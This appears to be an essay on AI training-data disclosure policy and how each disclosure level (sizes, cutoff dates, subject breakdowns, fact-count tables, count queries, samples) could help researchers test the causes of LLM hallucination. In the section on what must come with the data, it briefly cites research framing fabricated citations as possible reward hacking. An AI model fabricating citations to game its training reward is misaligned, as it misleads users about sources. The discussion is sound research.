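*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides disclosures into levels. Level 1 is documentation. Level 1a describes the data itself, including its size and processing, and 1b describes how the developer obtained it, including when and under what licences. Level 2 is access to the data. At 2a, an outsider can check whether the data includes a particular document. At 2b, the outsider can see part of the data, and at 2c all of it.

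They match each aim of disclosure laws, such as protecting privacy, to the lowest level that would serve it. Explaining hallucination isn't one of those aims, so the levels in the table are inferences from the levels' definitions. Most of the test designs are new proposals based on the experiments described earlier.

| Disclosure | Level | Test | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size, in a range | 1a | Compare whole models | Roughly how much computing the training took |
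| Collection dates | 1b | Compare events before and after the cutoff | Very little |
| Subject breakdown, with repeats | 1a | Compare subjects | The mix of data |
| Table of how many facts appear once, twice and so on | 1a | Compare the singleton rate with a base model's errors | How thoroughly the data covers each subject |
| Count queries | Between 2a and 2b | Relate errors to exposure, fact by fact | Whether particular people or works are in the data |
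| Random samples | 2b | Estimate the share of false statements | Some of the text |
| Full data and checkpoints | 2c, plus the saved models | Test causes | Everything |

### Total size

Blankvoort and colleagues could not find EU summaries from Google or Meta in January 2026, but both companies have since published some. *EU AI Act*, a website that compiles these summaries, puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in the top size band for training text and Microsoft's Phi-4 models in the middle one. If the Phi-4 models hallucinated more, the amount of training data would be only one possible reason. They almost certainly have far fewer parameters than Gemini 3 Pro, and each company has its own data mix and post-training.

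Disclosing the exact sizes of training datasets would help only a little. With ten models, a correlation between data size and hallucination would need to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even a significant correlation would be hard to attribute to data size, because newer models also tend to have more parameters and different post-training.

Comparing versions of one model, as Li and colleagues did with Baichuan 2, is more informative. A developer could publish hallucination rates for several checkpoints and give a range for the number of tokens each had processed. The checkpoints would have the same design and data sources, though the comparison still wouldn't show which facts the extra tokens repeated.

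### Events on either side of the cutoff

Suppose a model's training data ends on 31 March 2025. Questions about events in February and in April should be about equally hard, but only the February events can be in the data. If the model made clearly more errors on the April questions, that would be good evidence that missing data causes errors. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. According to *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019), it requires that the cases' characteristics not change abruptly at the cutoff.

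Tests of models trained only on old text support this use of the method, because those models' cutoffs are certain. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests several such models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Descriptions of events became harder for each model to predict around its cutoff. The later events did not become harder to predict for Llama 3.1, a modern model, so their descriptions weren't inherently harder.

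*LLMLagBench* already has suitable questions for current assistants, about seven for each week since 2021. It estimates a model's cutoff instead of starting from a disclosed one, but its results illustrate what the test would measure. The figures below are calculated from its average scores and refusal rates, with a partly correct answer counted as half right and a refusal as zero.

| | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong as a share of attempts |
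|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, events before February 2023 | 63% | 29% | 9% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after December 2024 | 3% | 95% | 2% | about half |
| GPT-OSS-120B, before September 2023 | 36% | 6% | 58% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, after | 10% | 32% | 58% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B, before January 2024 | 18% | 0% | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B, after | 7% | 13% | 80% | 92% |

All three models were wrong more often when they attempted questions about later events. But wrong answers as a share of all questions stayed about the same for two models and fell for Claude, because the models declined to answer more often. A study that reported only that share would find no sign that missing data matters. These periods also span years, so they don't provide the narrow comparison the method needs.

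Post-training can teach an assistant to decline questions about anything after a stated date, so a refusal doesn't necessarily show that the model lacks the information. Grok 4 declined 6.5% of questions about the period before its cutoff and 77% of those about the period after it. In *TiEBe*, Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even on events before its reported cutoff. Telling the models to guess would separate gaps in knowledge from refusals to answer.

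Coverage also falls gradually, because people keep writing about an event for years. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested models on new Korean words with known dates of first use. The five models it followed over time could define only 13–30% of the words from their own cutoff year. A comparison of events from February and April might therefore find only a small jump, because the February events may have very little coverage and the April events none. Researchers could add events from one and two years earlier, but older events may differ more in other ways.

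The disclosed date also has to be right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's actual cutoff can be up to a few months later than the stated one. To allow for this, researchers could leave out questions from the months on either side of the stated date. They could also check the date roughly without the developer's help. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates cutoffs from the verb tenses a model associates with different years, with an average error of about nine or ten months across 13 models. This method could detect an error of several years in the stated date, but not an error of one month.

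One-off news events make the best questions. Cheng and colleagues found that models' effective cutoffs for *New York Times* articles matched the end of their web data, unlike the cutoffs for Wikipedia pages, which exist in many versions. Questions about facts that have changed, such as Vietnamese place names, are less suitable. *ViAdminShift* points out that a plain question can make an up-to-date model seem outdated, while a question that names the change overstates how well the model would answer an ordinary user.

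A single cutoff date is still a crude disclosure. *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) proposed that developers give a date range for every data source. If a developer's news archive ended in 2023 and its web pages in 2025, researchers could look for a change at each date.

### Amounts of text on each subject

Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) says that researchers who study hallucination may benefit from knowing which subject areas a dataset covers. The article doesn't describe a test, but researchers could compare a model's error rates between subjects with different amounts of training text.

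The blueprint, which Open Future developed with Mozilla, would provide part of the information needed for this test. Developers would disclose the size of each dataset, its percentage of the total, any over- or under-sampling and, where feasible, the proportions of categories such as languages or regions. The blueprint doesn't include a breakdown by subject, so a developer would have to sort its text into subjects to provide one.

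Sampling matters because repeating documents can substantially change the amount of text used in training. The Pile holds 825 gigabytes of documents, but *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) reports that it comes to 1,254 gigabytes after its developers gave some sources extra weight. In the invented example below, the developer uses the text on some subjects several times and only part of the text on others.

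| | Text collected, in tokens | Times used | Text in training, in tokens | Wrong when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 30 billion | 3 | 90 billion | 20% |
| Law | 80 billion | 1/2 | 40 billion | 30% |
| Football | 60 billion | 1/3 | 20 billion | 40% |
| Chemistry | 4 billion | 2 | 8 billion | 50% |

Subjects with more training text always have fewer errors, so the rank correlation is −1. If the developer disclosed only the text it collected, law would rank first and medicine third, and the correlation would weaken to −0.4.

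Now suppose the developer gives the amounts of training text as ranges, in billions of tokens, and each true amount is in the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| Top of range divided by bottom | Medicine | Law | Football | Chemistry | Possible orders, out of 24 | Possible rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28–285 | 13–126 | 6–63 | 2.5–25 | 12 | −1 to 0 |
| 4 | 45–180 | 20–80 | 10–40 | 4–16 | 5 | −1 to −0.6 |
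| 1.9 | 65–124 | 29–55 | 15–28 | 6–11 | 1 | −1 |

If the developer discloses the amount of text on each subject only as a tenfold range, researchers can be certain only that the model had more text on medicine than on chemistry. The data could fit a perfect relationship between training coverage and hallucination, or none at all. Researchers can tell which of two subjects had more text only if the ratio between the two amounts is larger than the ratio between the top and bottom of each range. The model had twice as much text on law as on football, so ranges would have to be narrower than twofold to show the order of those two subjects.

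If the developer gives separate ranges for the text it collected and the number of times it used that text, the uncertainties multiply. Two ranges that each span a factor of 1.5 combine into one that spans a factor of 2.25, which is too wide for this test. Fixed bands like the EU's don't overlap, but several subjects can fall in the same one. For example, medicine, law and football would all fall in a band from 10 to 100 billion tokens.

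Even if the four subjects ranked in the order the coverage view predicts, that would be weak evidence. They would fall in that order by chance one time in 24, and law questions might be harder than medical ones. A better test would give two models from the same developer the same questions. If the newer model's training data contained twice as much text on medicine but the same amount on law, the coverage view predicts a larger improvement in medicine. General improvements in training would help both subjects, although new post-training could still affect them differently.

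A subject breakdown would still not show the difference in repetition between the football clubs and the parish churches. It is also probably the most commercially sensitive level 1 disclosure.

### How many facts appear once, twice and so on

A count table would show how repetition is distributed within a subject without naming a single fact. Here is an invented one for birthdays:

| Times stated | Facts | Statements |
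|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3–10 | 300,000 | 1,500,000 |
| More than 10 | 50,000 | 5,500,000 |
| Total | 2,850,000 | 10,000,000 |

The singleton rate is 20%. By the bounds given earlier, a calibrated base model should therefore give false birthdays at least 15.3% of the time, and at most 20.4% if it remembered every birthday in the data. Researchers could ask the base model about people in the proportions in which real text mentions them, and compare its error rate with those two figures:

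- An error rate of 18% would fit a model with perfect memory whose errors all concern people missing from the data.
- At 35%, about 15 percentage points would need another explanation, such as weak memory, interference or false data.
- At 10%, either the model is miscalibrated by at least 5 points or one of the theorem's assumptions fails.

This comparison could distinguish the coverage view from the statistical argument, which the experiments by Miao and Kearns couldn't do, but it can't distinguish weak memory from interference. Miao and Kearns warn that errors on direct questions and false statements in free writing can move in opposite directions, so researchers would need to measure both.

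A developer could also publish the model's innovation rate, from which Das and Srivastava derive minimum hallucination rates without having to measure calibration. To estimate this rate, the developer could have the base model write 10,000 birthday statements and count how many are missing from the training data. For a closed model, only the developer can do this, because it requires searching the training data.

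In subjects with patterns, such as chemistry, researchers could also use a count table to compare a model's false statements with the discoveries that the same data makes possible. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the singleton rate also limits how many true discoveries a calibrated model can be expected to make.

### Counts for a list of facts

Count queries would permit the strongest test short of full access to the training data. Researchers could choose 2,000 facts of one kind, such as the opening years of bridges. For each bridge, the developer would report how many passages give the correct year, how many give the most common wrong year, and how many mention the bridge at all. Researchers would then ask the model for each bridge's opening year twice, once normally and once with an instruction to guess.

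They could fit the forced answers to this equation:

log odds of a wrong answer = a + b × log(1 + correct passages) + c × log(1 + passages with the wrong year)

The coverage view predicts that b is negative, and the interference view predicts that c is positive. Answers given without the instruction would show how the guessing share changes with the number of mentions, including whether it peaks for bridges with only a few mentions.

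Asking the same kind of question about every bridge keeps the difficulty similar. Researchers could also give the model a page about each bridge and drop any question it still got wrong. The test wouldn't need an enormous sample. If the error rate were 60% for 500 bridges with about ten correct passages each in the training data, and 50% for 500 bridges with about a thousand each, the gap would be about three times its standard error.

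The queries should count how often the subject and the answer appear together. A high count for "1932" alone would not show that the training data linked that year to a particular bridge. Zhang and colleagues found that RedPajama models' answers were often wrong when they appeared very frequently in the training data, because many came from memorised or stock phrases.

Because this is still not an experiment, a negative b could be due to something other than the number of passages. Famous bridges have more passages, but those passages may also be more varied or more accurate.

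Shen and colleagues' level 2a offers only a yes or no, which can show whether a bridge is in the data, but not whether it is mentioned once or a thousand times. Marone and Van Durme show how a developer could provide such answers using little storage. Their program cuts the text into blocks of 50 characters, turns each block into a numerical code and records the codes in a compact table. To check whether a user's text is in the data, the program looks up the codes of its blocks in the table, with about one false match in a thousand. The table for the Pile takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the data, and contains no readable text.

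The method is better for checking whether the data contains a document than whether it contains a fact. A passage must be at least 99 characters long to guarantee that it contains a complete block, and any change of wording within a block prevents a match. The method could show whether a particular obituary was in the data, but not how many pages give the same birthday in other words.

### Random samples

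A random sample of the training data would let researchers estimate how much of it is false. If reviewers checked 1,000 medical statements and found 30 errors, the estimate would be 3%, with a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. If a model then answered 30% of medical questions incorrectly, copying false statements from the data could explain only a small part of that error rate, unless those statements were concentrated in the facts being tested. Comparing subjects would show whether models make more errors where the data is less accurate.

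Even if the overall rate of copying is low, a particular false claim may have been copied from the training data. To check, researchers would need to search the full data for the claim or ask the developer to count how often it appears.

Samples also can't replace a count table, because sampling makes common facts look rare. Suppose a fact appears 50 times in the training data and researchers receive a 1% sample of the text. If the fact appears in their sample at all, there is a 77% chance that it appears exactly once. A singleton rate calculated from the sample would be far too high.

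### Full data and checkpoints

If developers disclosed all the training data, researchers could use any method to count how often a fact appears, and could train smaller models with selected documents removed. If developers also disclosed checkpoints and the order of the training text, researchers could test causes of hallucination in the original model.

Developers usually shuffle their data, so chance largely determines when a model reaches a given page. If 10,000 facts each appear exactly once, the model has seen about 5,000 of them halfway through training. The rest should be just as difficult on average, because only the shuffling determined which facts came first. If the halfway checkpoint does better on the facts it has seen, a single exposure must have caused the difference.

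The same method works for facts with more mentions. For most facts with ten mentions, between three and seven will fall in the first half of training, and chance determines how many each fact gets. Researchers would have to compare facts within one stage of training, because developers often save selected data for the end. They could probably try this on OLMo now, before anyone asks a closed developer for the same material.

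Even this test would show only how exposure affects recall in an unfinished base model, not how often the finished assistant makes false statements.

### What must come with the data

To test any assistant, researchers need its abstention rate, the share of questions it declines to answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), extra post-training made a Qwen model decline 55.2% of PopQA questions. It correctly answered 40.2% of the questions it attempted, up from 22.3% before the extra training. Its wrong answers fell sharply, to about 27% of all questions, even though its pretraining data hadn't changed.

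Telling a model it can abstain can also change the apparent effect of coverage. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that doing so reduced fabricated citations for every type of question, and most of all for subjects that were real but obscure. The gap researchers find between obscure and famous subjects could therefore depend on the prompt. A developer that won't release the base model could at least publish right, wrong and declined answers under several instructions.

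*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that when post-training reinforced a false answer the model had produced, the model became less likely to choose "none of the above" on that question, and later checkpoints generally continued to recall the false answer. A count query on the pretraining data could return zero for a false statement learned this way. Developers should also disclose how many post-training questions the model couldn't answer and what response the training rewarded for them.

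Finally, researchers must be able to turn off web search. Kim, Jeon and Lee found that search narrowed the gap on new Korean words without closing it, so a test with search on would understate the importance of missing training data.

### Secrecy

Open Future argues that developers use trade secrecy too broadly. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. A dataset that anyone can download isn't secret, so it doesn't qualify. A summary doesn't let a rival reconstruct the data. The directive also lets lawmakers require disclosure in the public interest.

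These points are strongest for dates and count tables and weaker for a subject breakdown, since a rival could learn from the mix of subjects without seeing any text. Wider ranges would hide the exact mix, but the example of the four subjects shows how quickly they make the test useless. Publishing precise figures a year or two late would be better, as long as the developer kept the old model available for testing.

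Another option is to give the figures only to approved researchers. Shen and colleagues cite the EU's Digital Services Act as an example of access to part of a dataset. Under that law, regulators vet researchers who want data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that threatens its trade secrets.

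The law covers online platforms and search engines, so a similar scheme for training data would probably need new legislation. Researchers could work on computers controlled by the developer or a regulator and take away only results that staff had checked, such as the values of b and c for the bridges.

### Privacy

Count queries could reveal that a private person's name is in the data, and they could also leak text. Marone and Van Durme warn that someone with access to a full searchable index could recover whole documents by repeatedly extending a query. For example, a user could start with the opening of a letter, try thousands of possible next words and keep the one with a count above zero.

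A developer could prevent this by accepting only queries that pair a name with an answer, and by limiting each project to a few thousand queries. It could also refuse queries about private people, since researchers could run the test just as well on bridges, court cases and medical codes.

Rounding would have little effect on the test for common facts, because the equation uses the logarithm of the count, and the logarithms of 1,000 and 1,020 are almost the same. But rare facts matter most to the test, and adding random noise of two or three would make one mention look like none or four. Developers should therefore provide exact low counts only through secure access.

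Noise works much better for count tables. If the developer changed the number of singletons in the birthday table by a random amount of around 1,000, nobody could tell whether an ordinary page was in the data, and the singleton rate would change by only about 0.01 percentage points.

### Copyright liability

Shen and colleagues point out that complying with AB 2013 can increase a developer's risk of being sued. California would probably enforce the act under a law that caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation, so a developer may prefer to disclose too little rather than give rights holders evidence for a much larger claim.

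Asking about facts instead of passages would reduce this risk. Copyright doesn't protect the year a bridge opened, and disclosing that 40 passages mention it wouldn't identify any book. Random samples are harder to protect because reviewers have to read the text. The reviewers could agree to publish only error rates, but a court might still order them to reveal more. Lawmakers could bar the use of such research in lawsuits, though rights holders would have good reason to object.

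Shen and colleagues cite a US case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which a district court allowed rights holders to inspect training data for unauthorised use. Most of these tests would need less access than that.

### False reporting

A developer could publish wrong figures, by mistake or on purpose, and outsiders can rarely check them by questioning the model. Shen and colleagues use food labels as an example of what happens without checks. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this kind of sampling.

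Auditors could use random samples of training data to catch large errors in reported topic shares with little effort. Suppose a developer reports that medicine makes up 5% of its text when the true share is 2%. An auditor who draws 1,000 passages of equal length would expect about 50 on medicine but find about 20, far fewer than chance would explain.

The auditor has to choose the sample, or the developer could pick flattering passages. Before training, the developer could, for example, number its documents and publish a cryptographic code calculated from the whole collection. The auditor later picks numbers at random and uses the code to check whether the developer has altered the documents it hands over. This doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that collection. Shen and colleagues suggest research on cryptographic proofs and secure hardware that could prove this.

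Questioning a model can't prove that it was trained on a particular piece of ordinary text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains that a convincing test needs a known rate of false alarms, which would require knowing how the same model would behave if it hadn't been trained on the text. The paper recommends planted text, known as canaries, as one solution. For example, a newspaper could invent a person, choose one of 365 birthdays at random and add an item giving that birthday to its archive. A model that had never seen the archive would have about a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right date, so correct answers about several such people would be strong evidence that the developer had used the archive.
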